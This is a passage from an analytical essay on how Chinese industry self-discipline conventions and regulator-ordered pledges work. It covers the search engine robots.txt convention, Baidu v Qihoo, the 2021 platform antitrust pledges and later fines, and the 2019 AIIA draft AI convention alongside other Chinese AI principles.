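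The full text is in DigiChina's *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services* (2012). Several of its 22 articles repeat familiar promises to obey the law, resist pornography and compete fairly. Article 7 adds a concrete duty to follow international industry practice and obey robots.txt. The English translation uses "respect" for the verb, but the Chinese 遵守 is the ordinary word for complying with a rule. Robots.txt mainly governs the copying of web pages, and the convention deals with users' privacy in a different article. TechZone360's description of the agreement as stopping companies from mining each other's private user data is therefore misleading.

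Article 8 limits how website owners may use robots.txt. They may exclude search engines only for reasons the industry generally recognises as reasonable, and they may not use the file to compete unfairly. If a large site blocks a single search engine because its crawler overloads the site's servers, the exclusion would probably be acceptable. If the site's owner runs a competing search engine and just wants to keep a newcomer's results poor, Article 8 should rule it out. Articles 7 and 8 together look like a compromise between Baidu, which wanted Qihoo to obey its robots.txt file, and Qihoo, which wanted access to Baidu's sites.

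Article 9 required search engines to delete content they had already indexed in breach of robots.txt, and to remove the links to it, once the rights holder sent a proper legal notice. The dispute in Baidu's pending lawsuit was an obvious first case for the clause.

The search convention's enforcement rules are stricter than those of 2002, when only fellow members could demand an investigation and the worst penalty was expulsion. Under Article 15, any organisation or individual may report a breach. If the breach has done harm, the ISC's self-discipline committee may issue an internal warning or condemn the company publicly in most of the country's mainstream media. Public condemnation could seriously damage a search engine that depends on users' trust. Disputes between signatories go to talks and then to mediation, as in 2002. If mediation fails, the dispute can go to the regulators with a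 suggestion on how to handle it.

Under Article 20, companies vote on points they cannot agree on. The committee then uses the result as an important basis for its advice to the authorities. The article does not specify what majority is needed or whether Baidu's vote counts for more than the smallest search engine's.

The convention also applies to some companies that did not sign it. Under Article 3, it covers the ISC's members and companies that joined the 2002 convention, and everyone else is encouraged to follow it. The ISC could therefore consider a portal that signed in 2002 subject, ten years later, to detailed rules on crawlers that it had never seen. Only signatories face the penalties in Article 15.

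### Baidu v Qihoo

The Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court ruled on Baidu's lawsuit against Qihoo on 7 August 2014, having heard the case the previous October. Baidu had sought 100 million yuan and an end to Qihoo's copying from its website and discussion forums. The court found that in August 2012 Qihoo had used its browser and search engine to take Baidu's content without consent. According to SHINE's *Court backs Baidu against Qihoo*, the court held that Qihoo had competed unfairly by ignoring robots.txt, a widely accepted rule of the search industry.

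The court awarded Baidu 700,000 yuan, including 500,000 for economic losses (China Daily, 2014). This was less than 1 per cent of the sum Baidu wanted. The judges dismissed its other claims, so it apparently did not get an order to stop the copying. That would fit with Article 8 of the search convention, which requires a website to have a good reason to shut out a search engine, but neither newspaper reports why the judges dismissed these claims.

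Both newspapers describe robots.txt as the rule that Qihoo broke, and neither mentions the convention. Qihoo's conduct also took place about three months before the signing, so the convention could at most have confirmed an existing custom. That custom was easy to establish because search engines around the world had followed robots.txt since the 1990s, and Article 7 itself refers to international practice. The search convention is therefore better evidence of ethics that predate it than the terminal software convention is, but a court also has less need of it.

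### Article 3 of the 2022 interpretation

Eight years later the Supreme People's Court made this use of conventions a general rule. It published an interpretation of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law on 16 March 2022, which took effect four days later (Mok, 2022, *Interpretation on Several Issues Concerning the Application of the «PRC Anti-Unfair Competition Law»*). Such interpretations bind China's lower courts.

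Article 3 explains how to decide what commercial ethics require, and Schwegman's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues Judicial Interpretation of Anti-Unfair Competition Law* has a translation. A court may recognise as commercial ethics a code of conduct that people in a particular field of business generally follow and accept. To judge whether a company has violated those ethics, it must weigh the circumstances of the case, including:

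- industry rules or business practices
- the company's state of mind
- the free choice of the parties it deals with
- the effects on consumers, on the order of competition and on the public interest

When it does so, the court "may refer to" practice norms, technical norms and self-discipline conventions. The law firm Buren explains that these can come from the authorities in charge of an industry, industry associations or self-regulatory organisations.

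The word "may" in the rule gives judges more freedom than the 2014 judgment did, which by DS Avocats' description required them to consider conventions. A judge can read a convention and decide that it proves nothing. The rule also lists conventions alongside norms written by regulators, without ranking them.

Lawyers disagree about how widely an industry must accept a standard before it counts as commercial ethics. Global Law Office (2022) concludes that commercial ethics no longer need to be "generally recognized", whereas the translated article still refers to codes that are generally followed and recognised. The court's draft of August 2021 defined commercial ethics as the norms that a field generally recognises and follows. Under the final version, courts "can" recognise such norms as commercial ethics. General acceptance is now one way to qualify rather than the definition, so Global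 Law Office is probably right that a standard accepted by only part of an industry could qualify. A plaintiff will still do better with a rule that nearly everyone follows.

Mondaq reports that the court's judges explained at a press conference that they meant the standards of a trade, not everyday morality. Fast-changing industries such as the internet often have no settled custom to consult, and according to the law firm CMS, the court hoped Article 3 would lead regulators and industry bodies to write more standards. This gives associations like the ISC a reason to produce conventions beyond the tasks that statutes assign them. It also makes the conventions somewhat circular as evidence, because an association that knows judges will consult its text can write down the ethics it would like its industry to have.

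### Legal effect without a signature

Under Article 3, a convention can help a plaintiff win damages even if its own sanctions are weak or absent. When a company sues a rival under the general clause, the judge asks what the trade considers proper, and the plaintiff offers the convention as part of the answer. Whether the defendant signed it is not decisive, because the question is what the industry accepts. For the same reason, a company does not gain immunity by leaving a convention.

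The two leading cases support this only in part. In each, Qihoo acted before the relevant convention existed, so signing it cannot have made Qihoo liable. But Qihoo later signed both conventions, which made it awkward to argue that the industry did not recognise their contents. A company that had refused to sign from the start and explained why would have a better defence.

If judges would apply a convention's rule to any company in the sector, the threat of a lawsuit won't keep a company from signing. Suppose that a company means to break the rule and faces a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 5 million yuan, the sum in Tencent's case. Its expected loss is 500,000 yuan whether or not it signs. Signing adds to that loss only to the extent that it spoils a defence in court. Courts can therefore make a convention matter more while a regulator still learns little from the list of signatories.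 Companies do gain a reason to take part in the drafting, because courts may apply the wording to them even if they don't sign.

Much of a typical convention is useless to a plaintiff. No judge could find that a company had failed to "strengthen social responsibility" (Article 13 of the search convention), and a promise to obey the law adds no new duty. The useful clauses describe a specific act by one company against another, such as disabling its software or ignoring its robots.txt. They also need some basis in what companies in the field already do, because the court looks for accepted standards.

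Under the 2021 draft, a plaintiff also had to show that the conduct disrupted competition; proving a financial loss was not enough. Article 2 is therefore poorly suited to enforcing a promise that protects the public and no competitor in particular, and the same problem would arise with the AI commitments of 2024.

A convention's subject also limits its use in court. The search convention covers services that help users find information online. Its description of crawlers is broad enough to include those that collect e-mail addresses for junk mail, but it requires search engines to obey robots.txt, not crawler operators in general. If a company ignored the file while collecting pages to train a language model, a plaintiff could cite the convention as evidence of what crawler operators in general consider proper. The defendant would answer that it doesn't run a search engine and that its own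 industry has made no such agreement. The judge would then need other evidence, such as what AI developers do in practice.

### Whose ethics?

Conventions can also serve established companies. Liang Shangshang (1998), in *论行业协会的反竞争行为*, warned that industry associations lend themselves to anti-competitive conduct because their members are profit-seeking companies in the same trade. Chinese associations were setting price floors that year. A convention on technical conduct is less crude than a price floor, but it can favour the same companies. Once courts treat the convention as evidence of ethics, a newcomer who breaks it looks dishonest as well as disruptive.

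Both judgments favoured the established company. Qihoo had been competing in search for only a few weeks when it ignored the market leader's file. In messaging, the Supreme People's Court protected Tencent's business model partly because it was common in the industry, a test that tends to favour companies whose practices are already widespread. Qihoo also lost its own lawsuit, in which it accused Tencent of abusing a dominant position and demanded 150 million yuan. According to JETRO's *2014年中国法院10大知识产权案件简介*, the Guangdong court held that Qihoo had defined the market wrongly. The Supreme People's Court redefined the market but found too little evidence that Tencent had imposed unlawful restrictions or tied its products together.

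Some of the evidence counts against the objection. KouKou Bodyguard disparaged QQ and took over parts of its screen, which a court could condemn without any sympathy for incumbents. Article 8 of the search convention gave newcomers an argument against being excluded, although the reasons for excluding them only have to satisfy "the sector", which includes their larger rivals. The damages awarded to Baidu were too small to drive anyone out of the search business. Under Article 3, judges have to consider consumers and the public interest, which gives a defendant a way to attack a self-serving convention.

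Competition law limits what these conventions can contain. The State Council's *关于行业协会的反垄断指南* (2024), antitrust guidelines for industry associations, note that these bodies consist mainly of competitors. The guidelines call for stronger self-discipline but forbid associations to organise monopoly agreements, whether written or oral. A convention that fixed prices would plainly break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to robots.txt, because each website decides for itself which crawlers to exclude, and a newcomer would have to show that the companies had agreed to shut it out.

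## Data, finance and platform pledges, 2016 to 2022

Baidu waited nearly two years for its judgment against Qihoo, but regulators can act within days. Between 2016 and 2022 they acted against online lenders, app makers, platforms and games companies, and companies in all four industries made public promises at around the same time. If signing a pledge earns a company gentler treatment, the effect should be easiest to find in these cases.

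### Online lending

Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms match lenders with borrowers. The number of Chinese platforms grew from 200 in 2012 to 3,769 in November 2015, according to Huang Yiping, Shen Yan and Wang Jingyi (2015), three researchers at Peking University. Of the 3,439 platforms they studied, 1,073 (31 per cent) were already in trouble. The risk was higher for platforms that were new, disclosed little, offered extreme interest rates or guaranteed investors their money back with interest.

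The central bank and three financial regulators set up the National Internet Finance Association on 25 March 2016, according to China Banking News. The State Council had approved it on condition that it follow guidelines that ten government agencies had issued the year before. China Daily's *2016* (2017) describes its job as writing industry rules and self-discipline mechanisms. The association's 2016 convention therefore came from a body that regulators had founded to write such rules, whereas the ISC describes itself as non-governmental.

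Lenders were keen to join the association. CreditEase won a seat on the standing council, and its New York-listed subsidiary Yirendai announced this in English the same day in *CreditEase Elected as a Standing Council Member* (2016). Membership apparently also appealed to foreign investors, who might take it as a sign that Beijing approved of the company.

On 12 April, 18 days after the association's launch, the State Council's general office issued a plan to clean up internet finance, so the convention had little time to work by itself.

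China's peer-to-peer lending industry had about 5,000 platforms at its peak. They had lent more than $150 billion from 50 million investors, or about $3,000 each, according to Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). Three platforms were left in early November 2020, and none by the middle of the month, an official at the banking regulator said in Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). In August 2020, the head of the regulator had said that the platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan. Police had recovered about a tenth of that sum by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

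The convention can't fairly be blamed for these losses, since nearly a third of the platforms in the Peking University sample were in trouble before it existed, but it is hard to see how it could have helped. A platform that meant to run off with its investors' money could promise honesty without giving anything up. An honest platform still lacked reliable information on borrowers, because China had little credit reporting. Huang, Shen and Wang wanted entry requirements, risk controls and disclosure standards, and they doubted that local finance offices could supervise platforms that lent across the country. A voluntary code can include such standards, but an industry association can't bar non-members from the market.

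Some of the 5,000 platforms collapsed, and regulators pushed out others. The state's part in the fall to zero also bears on whether self-discipline pledges earned companies leniency. Once officials had decided that the industry should go, no company survived as a P2P lender, regardless of what it had signed or who sat on the association's council.

### Data conventions before and after the rules

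CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, released a convention on data flows between companies on 27 April 2016. More than 80 companies, including Alibaba, JD and Didi, backed a second version, according to USITO's *CAICT releases 2nd version of the Data Flows Convention*. The drafters included CAICT's Internet Law Research Center. CAICT said it had written the convention ahead of laws and regulations, to set out principles for the industry. This is the clearest statement so far that a convention was meant as a trial run for regulation. It is unclear whether it worked as one, because the Data Security Law followed only in 2021, and a shared subject does not prove that the law's drafters borrowed from the convention.

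The convention on network data security in the telecoms and internet industries (电信和互联网行业网络数据安全自律公约) dates from around 2019, when more regulation was already under way. CAC had published draft measures on data security on 28 May that year, and four government departments were running a campaign against apps that abused personal information. The *Cyber Security Annual Report* from the law firm Zhonglun has chapters on that campaign and on draft rules for children's data and for sending personal information abroad.

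MIIT started its own one-year campaign in July. It aimed to complete data security checks on every telecoms company, 50 major internet companies and 200 popular apps by the end of October, according to China Daily's *China starts campaign to protect data security* (2019). So a telecoms company faced a check whether or not it signed anything. A signature might have impressed the inspectors, but they could see for themselves how the company stored its data.

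In 2021 the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law created binding duties covering much of this subject. That November CAC published draft regulations that compiled these duties and expanded some of them. The ISC's July 2026 convention on AI agents again covers personal information, five years after China passed a statute on it. If conventions only tested rules before they became law, there should be little need for one by then, unless agents raise questions that the statute leaves open.

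### The meeting of 13 April 2021

On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019. Alibaba had made merchants "pick one of two" (二选一): a shop on its platforms could not also open on a rival's or join the rival's sales promotions. SAMR also sent Alibaba a letter listing 16 corrections to make. It was the first time the Chinese authorities had published such a letter with an antitrust fine, according to *Record-breaking antitrust fine* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

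Three days later SAMR, CAC and the tax authority called in 34 internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan, JD, ByteDance and Trip.com. In its statement on the meeting, SAMR told them to "know reverence and keep the rules". It listed eight problems and named forced exclusivity as the worst. Others included buying up start-ups before they could compete, charging regular customers more, leaking data and breaking tax law.

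The companies had one month to inspect themselves and correct every problem. They also had to publish a "commitment to operate lawfully and in compliance" (依法合规经营承诺) and accept public supervision. SAMR would then check on them and severely punish any forced exclusivity or similar violations it found. The statement added that the state still supported the platform economy.

According to the 2021 annual report of SAMR's antitrust arm (国家反垄断局, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*), the regulator gave each company its own list of things to correct. Each company therefore had two sets of obligations, a detailed one from the regulator and a public one in its own words, and the public could hold it only to the second.

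SAMR published the pledges on its website over three days. CGTN's *China's Big Techs pledge compliance after Alibaba's anti-trust $2.8b fine* (2021), a report by the state broadcaster, counted 12 published on Wednesday 14 April. Another 11 followed on Thursday and the last 11 on Friday.

These were convened pledges, with no association to mediate disputes and no right for signatories to leave by giving notice. Yet their title uses *chengnuo*, the same word as in the title of the 2024 AI Safety Commitments. In Chinese practice, a company may make a public promise in its own name solely because a regulator demanded it. The word in the 2024 title is therefore poor evidence of Western influence.

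### What the companies promised

Caixin's *China’s Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms’ Vows of Virtue* (2021) compares several of the pledges. A news item from the stockbroker uSMART, *京東集團、百度及美團回升2%-4% 三者發平台企業依法經營承諾*, has more on Baidu's and Meituan's. Qu and Hu describe Alibaba's pledge in *China antitrust*.

| Company | Main promises | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Obey antitrust and e-commerce law, end exclusivity, protect consumers, strengthen internal governance, help regulators keep "market order" | Exclusivity, by asking merchants |
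| Meituan | Not force merchants to pick one of two "through unreasonable means", not use technology to restrict competition, report mergers as the law requires | Mergers, in part; exclusivity only if "unreasonable" is clear |
| Baidu | Seven promises, including no monopoly agreements and better protection of privacy and intellectual property | Very little |
| ByteDance and Kuaishou | Rid their video platforms of shoddy goods and unsafe food | Goods on sale, by buying samples |
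| Bilibili | Stop anti-competitive behaviour, tackle false advertising, protect consumers | Advertisements |
| Tencent | Take down illegal advertising, uphold product quality | Advertisements |

The companies adapted the promises to their businesses. A video platform with growing live-streamed sales made promises about bad goods, and a search engine made promises about privacy. That makes the pledges a little more informative than the 2002 internet convention, which had the same text for every signatory. But most of the promises restated the law, and the ones the press reported had no figures and no deadlines beyond the month SAMR had set.

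Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China’s Antitrust Laws* (2021) quotes Meituan's promise not to force merchants to choose "through unreasonable means". Article 17 of the Antimonopoly Law has a similar qualification, forbidding a dominant company to tie its trading partners to itself "without justified reason". A merchant with a complaint would have had to argue about what was reasonable, and SAMR would have decided.

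SAMR knew how to extract more precise commitments. In December 2021 it let the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix buy part of Intel's business on several conditions. For certain storage drives, SK Hynix could not charge Chinese customers more than the average price of the previous 24 months, on comparable terms. It also had to expand output for five years and help a competitor enter the market. An outsider with the sales records could check each of these conditions. If SAMR had wanted the April pledges to be checkable, it could have asked for numbers. It probably relied on the private lists for corrections and wanted something else from the public texts, such as a visible sign that every large platform had understood the message.

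On the morning their pledges came out, Baidu's shares rose by about 3 per cent, JD's by 2 and Meituan's by 4. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the pledges to be expensive, because all three stocks had been falling for days and any sign that the worst was over would have lifted them.

### Meituan from pledge to fine

Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, published its pledge on 14 April. On 26 April SAMR announced that it was investigating the company (Chandler and Barrett, 2021, *Beijing orders Meituan, like Alibaba, to shape up—or else*). More than two weeks remained of the month allowed for corrections.

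SAMR did not break its word, because it had threatened heavier punishment for violations it found after the month but had never offered an amnesty for older ones. 国家反垄断局 also writes that the investigation built on extensive earlier checks. Officials were therefore probably already looking at Meituan when SAMR put Meituan's pledge online, and they had better evidence of the company's conduct than the pledge.

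Investigators found that Meituan had pressed merchants into exclusive contracts since 2018 by charging different commission rates and delaying the listing of merchants that refused. On 8 October SAMR fined the company 3.442 billion yuan, which China Daily reported as 3 per cent of its 2020 domestic sales of 114.748 billion yuan. Meituan also had to refund 1.289 billion yuan in deposits that merchants had paid under the exclusive contracts, and it received its own letter listing 15 corrections.

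The law allows a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales, so 3 per cent was towards the lower end. SAMR said it chose this figure because Meituan had volunteered important evidence that investigators did not have, stopped the exclusivity, and refunded deposits, according to uSMART's *美團將上繳34.42億元"反壟斷罰款", 為今年以來第4家遭罰款3%企業* (2021). The April pledge may have pushed Meituan to do some of this sooner, but SAMR rewarded the conduct and the help with its inquiry rather than the pledge itself.

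Companies that had made no April pledge were fined at the same rate. Sherpa's (食派士), an English-language food delivery platform in Shanghai, was not among the 34, and the city's regulator fined it 3 per cent for abusing its dominant position. The drug company Yangtze River and the electrical manufacturer Bull were also fined 3 per cent, though for fixing resale prices. Sherpa's is the best comparison because it was in the same trade as Meituan, but it was far smaller and its fine came to only 1.17 million yuan. A regulator may well choose a different rate when the fine would run to billions.

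The size of the fines explains why a company would sign even if it doubted that signing helped. One percentage point of Meituan's sales was 1.147 billion yuan. If Meituan thought a pledge had a 1 per cent chance of lowering a future fine by that amount, the pledge was worth about 11.5 million yuan, far more than it costs to write one. A company's eagerness to sign is therefore weak evidence that regulators reward signing.

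In another instance of *biaotai*, Meituan said after the fine was set that it sincerely accepted the decision and would better "obey and serve" the country's economic and social development.

### Tencent and Trip.com

Tencent's pledge came out on 15 April. On 10 July SAMR prohibited a merger between two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, that would have strengthened Tencent's hold on that market. Tencent had offered commitments to save the deal, but after several rounds of discussion SAMR decided they would not sufficiently protect competition. Two weeks later SAMR ordered Tencent to give up most of its exclusive music rights within 30 days and fined it 500,000 yuan over an old acquisition it had failed to report.

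Neither decision punished Tencent for breaking its public pledge. If the pledge had earned Tencent any goodwill, it was not enough to save the merger or the music contracts.

The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau (国家反垄断局) claims that forced exclusivity on platforms had "basically stopped" by the end of 2021. If so, the two large fines probably did more than the pledges. But the bureau is hardly a neutral judge of its own campaign, and its claim was wrong about hotels. On 25 July 2026 SAMR found that Trip.com, one of the 34 companies that made pledges in 2021, had abused its dominant position. According to an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, Trip.com required some hotels to deal only with it, and cut their visibility or withdrew benefits if they did not. It required other hotels to match or undercut their prices on rival platforms, and its software lowered their prices automatically.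 Most of this conduct went back to 2020, before the pledge.

Trip.com had not always written the exclusivity into contracts. It used hotel labels and search traffic, which outsiders find hard to see, so the public supervision SAMR had asked for in 2021 is of limited use against the practice. SAMR's investigators went through more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and examined the algorithms.

Trip.com was fined 3.522 billion yuan, or 7.5 per cent of its domestic sales in 2025, and had 1.658 billion yuan of income confiscated. The fine was the highest as a percentage of sales in any Chinese platform case of this type. It fits the April 2021 threat to punish later violations severely, though Slaughter and May read it more generally as a sign of stricter enforcement.

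In May 2026 CAC announced that 14 platforms had made 139 commitments on their algorithms, and TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) lists Trip.com among the companies that pledged new measures. SAMR, which had opened its investigation in January, still fined the company in July. The two regulators may not coordinate on such matters, and a promise to one does not necessarily influence the other. Trip.com published another 19 measures on the day of the fine.

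A penalty decision was more useful to a rival than a pledge. In December 2023, JD won 1 billion yuan from Alibaba in court over the kind of conduct for which SAMR had fined Alibaba. A merchant or competitor who sues after such a decision can start from the regulator's findings. In the April pledge, Alibaba made only a general promise to obey laws that already bound it.

### The games convention

In a notice on 30 August 2021, the state restricted online games for minors to between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *People’s Republic of China Legal Update* (Xiao, 2021) discusses the notice. The earlier controls had been looser (Huang, 2021, *China goes where few parents dare to tread*). About a week later the authorities warned games companies, including Tencent and NetEase, against a "solitary focus" on profit, according to *China warns gaming firms against a ‘solitary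 focus of pursuing profit’* (Liu, 2021).

On 23 September, the games committee of a publishing association and 213 companies released a convention against gaming addiction. The association answers directly to the Party's propaganda department, according to the South China Morning Post. Signatories promised to build anti-addiction features into their games, filter unhealthy content and boycott overseas platforms. Automaton's *Chinese game companies will self-regulate boys’ love content and effeminate male characters* (2021) adds that the convention requires players to verify their real names and that large companies helped to draft it.

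As in April, a state measure and a warning came before a public promise. But this time an association wrote the text, and hundreds of companies signed the same clauses. The authorities had summoned only some of the industry. The convention extended their demands to many smaller companies that officials would otherwise have had to approach one by one.

One clause also went beyond restating the law. Chinese players could get around the time limits by playing domestic games on foreign platforms, and Sixth Tone's *China’s Gaming Body to Bar Local Games on Foreign Platforms* (2021) explains that the convention barred companies from offering them there. A company that complied could lose sales, but it would lose less if its rivals complied too, because players could not then switch to another domestic game on the same foreign platform. An agreement among competitors therefore makes sense for this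 clause even if nobody is trying to flatter the authorities.

If the convention was a bid for leniency, it came late, because the state had already set the limits on hours. At best, signing could influence how strictly officials enforced those limits or whether they added more.

On some subjects, a convened pledge suits the state better than a convention. On 1 August 2025, a few weeks after SAMR had summoned platforms over cut-throat competition, Meituan, Taobao, Ele.me and JD each published promises to restrain their discounts, including not to sell far below cost. Cheng (2025), in *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting*, calls this a coordinated response. If the same companies had signed a common text on prices organised by an industry association, it would have come close to the price floors of 1998 and to what the 2024 antitrust guidelines forbid. When companies issue separate statements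 after a summons, the regulator does the coordinating and the companies run less risk of an antitrust case.

### Leniency or submission?

The argument that regulators were lenient starts with how few companies they punished. In 2021, SAMR and its local offices fined three platforms for abusing a dominant position: Alibaba, Meituan and Sherpa's. Of the 34 companies that made pledges that April, 32 received no such fine that year. Trip.com fared best, as it continued to use its market power for almost five years before SAMR opened a formal investigation.

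But most of the 32 were in little danger, because only a company with a dominant position can commit this offence, and a small grocery app or a second-tier online shop does not have one. Trip.com did have one, with more than half its market from 2020. Its long reprieve can be explained by a general slackening of enforcement against large platforms, which would probably have benefited it with or without a pledge. Slaughter and May describe its case as the first major antitrust action against a technology company since those against Alibaba and Meituan.

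This fits the argument of the legal scholar Zhang (2021) in *Agility Over Stability*, a study of the platform crackdown. Zhang models Chinese regulation as an interaction between the top leadership, the regulators, companies and the public. The leadership holds the power but chronically lacks information, so policy tends to swing between very lax and very harsh enforcement. If that is right, a company's treatment depends heavily on when in the swing its conduct is noticed. Meituan and Trip.com made similar promises in the same week, but SAMR investigated Meituan within a fortnight and Trip.com after nearly five years.

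All 34 platforms at the meeting made pledges, so no one can compare them with platforms that refused, and SAMR could not tell from the pledges which companies were sincere. But the pledges showed the public and lower-level officials that even the largest private companies accepted the regulator's authority. Bloomberg interpreted the pledges this way at the time, describing companies that "rush to publicly align themselves with Beijing" in *Tencent Joins China Tech Firms in Pledging Antitrust Compliance* (2021), published by Daily Maverick.

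The submission reading therefore explains more of what happened in April 2021, but it leaves out a benefit to the companies, which had a month to drop their exclusive contracts before the threat of heavier penalties took effect. A company that used that month could reduce its exposure, and Meituan's fine suggests that SAMR gave credit for stopping and paying money back. The credit was for changes in behaviour that investigators could verify, so a company that changed its contracts and published a dull pledge would presumably have got it too.

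The pledges may have won the companies no favours, but the companies may still have been right to think that refusing to publish was too risky. SAMR had ordered all 34 to publish, and a single company missing from its website would have been conspicuous in a week when Alibaba's record fine was still in the news. No company refused, so it is unclear how SAMR would have responded.

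## The first Chinese AI conventions and the rules that followed, 2017 to 2023

The platforms made their 2021 promises after regulators had acted. AI is a better test of whether a convention can also shape later rules, because the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published a draft AI convention in May 2019, more than two years before the cyberspace regulator, the CAC, published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

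### How AIIA took up the form

The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called for attention to ethics as well as technology, and AIIA formed that October to help carry out the plan. In June 2019, DigiChina counted more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs in the alliance. The vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Qihoo, and Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities.

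Few of the members built general AI systems. Luong and Arnold sorted the 158 companies on a March 2020 membership list that sold only AI by their main product. Business software and consulting made up 29 per cent, data storage and processing 18 per cent, and facial recognition 7 per cent. Only 2 per cent, or about three companies, worked on general-purpose tools. The 2019 draft doesn't go into detail about any one technology, which would have been hard to do in a text that all the members could sign.

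Some companies had asked for rules. Danit Gal writes in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta that the chief executives of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals on AI ethics to China's annual political meetings in March 2019. Tencent had announced its own principles the year before, saying that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The companies may have wanted rules, or they may have been engaging in *biaotai*, a public declaration of support for official policy, since the 2017 plan had already put ethics on the agenda.

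### The draft of 31 May 2019

AIIA invited comments on its draft from members and the public until 30 June. The draft's Chinese title, 人工智能行业自律公约, uses the word for a convention (公约), but in DigiChina's translation the preamble ends with "we make the following commitments". A Chinese industry body was therefore combining a convention with commitments five years before the AI Safety Commitments.

The draft has 18 articles in four chapters, the first of which (Articles 1 to 4) sets out aims. AI should respect human freedom and dignity, and developers should prevent it from weakening or replacing humanity's position. AI should also improve people's lives, avoid bias, and not worsen existing dangers or cause new ones. Patriotism and socialist morality, which appear in the 2002 internet convention, are absent.

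The second chapter (Articles 5 to 9) contains the principles that matter most for safety. Under Article 5, signatories promise to keep AI systems secure and controllable throughout their life, assess their risks and make them harder to tamper with. They also promise that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control. The article does not specify who must be able to take over, how fast, or how a company should test this, so companies with products as different as self-driving cars and marketing software would have had to decide these details themselves.

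In Article 6, signatories promise to make the logic, decisions and results of their systems explainable, predictable, traceable and verifiable, which is more than anyone could deliver. Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020), in the survey *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, judged the techniques for explaining and verifying AI too immature for wide commercial use. Even proving simple properties of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, can take an impractical amount of computation. A costly signal has to be easier for sincere companies to send than for careless ones, but a sincere company that read Article 6 literally would have had to refuse to sign, while a careless one could have signed without considering whether it could comply.

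The other principles are more familiar. Article 7 requires companies to collect personal information only when doing so is legal, legitimate and necessary, a standard already in the Cybersecurity Law. Article 8 calls on them to decide in advance who is responsible at each stage, and suggests insurance to spread the risks. Article 9 calls on them to keep testing their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief.

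Under the third chapter (Articles 10 to 14), companies are to review their work for ethical problems, help write standards that make the principles measurable, share tools and data, and retrain people whose jobs AI has replaced. Article 12 would have committed Alibaba and Tencent, as signatories, to strive to break platform monopolies, two years before the market regulator SAMR fined Alibaba. Article 14 calls for continued research on the potential risks of AI development but sets no budget and does not require anyone to publish the results.

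Gal describes Article 10, which covers ethical reviews and industry supervision, as unique among AI principles worldwide and a significantly stronger form of enforcement. That seems generous because, although the reviews are a real duty, signatories promise to build supervision only "progressively", and the draft specifies no supervisor or penalty.

The last chapter (Articles 15 to 18) is thinner than its 2002 counterpart. Signatories agree to obey the law. Article 16 encourages companies, universities and individuals to practise the convention and accept public supervision, but provides no way to complain. Article 17 supports narrower conventions for particular industries, much like the annexes the 2002 text allowed. Article 18 gives AIIA the power to write, revise and interpret the convention. The 2002 text required two-thirds of the members to consent to an amendment, whereas AIIA could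 apparently have changed a company's promises after the company had signed.

It is unclear whether AIIA ever adopted a final version. DigiChina could not tell in June 2019 whether all members would be expected to sign, and Gal's undated essay discusses what would follow if the convention "materialises". Wu, Huang and Gong, who surveyed Chinese AI principles in 2020, do not mention it. AIIA may have adopted one quietly, but no list of signatories is known. Without signatures, regulators could not have learned from the text which companies were willing to cooperate. The text is evidence only of what AIIA and its secretariat, the state institute CAICT, thought an AI convention should contain.

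### Three texts in four weeks

Two groups of scientists and advisers published AI principles at almost the same time. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Universities and research institutes endorsed the principles the same day, as did an industry league, separate from AIIA, that Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) describes as including firms like Baidu.

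On 17 June an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued eight governance principles, which DigiChina translated. Zeng was involved here too, and the state broadcaster CGTN quoted him in its report on the principles (Liu, 2019). According to Gal, the science ministry backed both texts, while the industry ministry, MIIT, backed AIIA's draft. This split may be why China got three sets of similar principles within a month.

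All three ask for safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. They differ more on who should do what. The expert committee addressed everyone involved in AI and did not ask anyone to sign. The Beijing principles had endorsers, most of them academic. Only AIIA wrote its text as a convention, with companies as the main signatories.

AIIA's draft is the most concrete of the three on human control, because it requires that a person be able to take over, while the other two ask only for controllable systems. It is the vaguest on distant risks. The Beijing principles encourage research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The expert committee wanted research on risks from increasingly advanced AI. Article 14 of AIIA's draft mentions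 only potential risks and the industry's needs. Scientists could discuss superintelligence at no commercial cost, whereas AIIA's members had products to sell, and Article 13 of their draft aims to alleviate public concerns about AI.

### What the drafters borrowed

The evidence of foreign influence is strongest for the Beijing principles. Wu, Huang and Gong report that researchers at the Beijing Academy collected more than 20 proposals for AI principles in 2018 and compared their vocabulary. Zeng is the first author of the paper they cite, so he knew the international literature well when he led the drafting a few months later. He also added his own philosophy of "optimizing symbiosis", which Gal traces to the Chinese idea of harmony.

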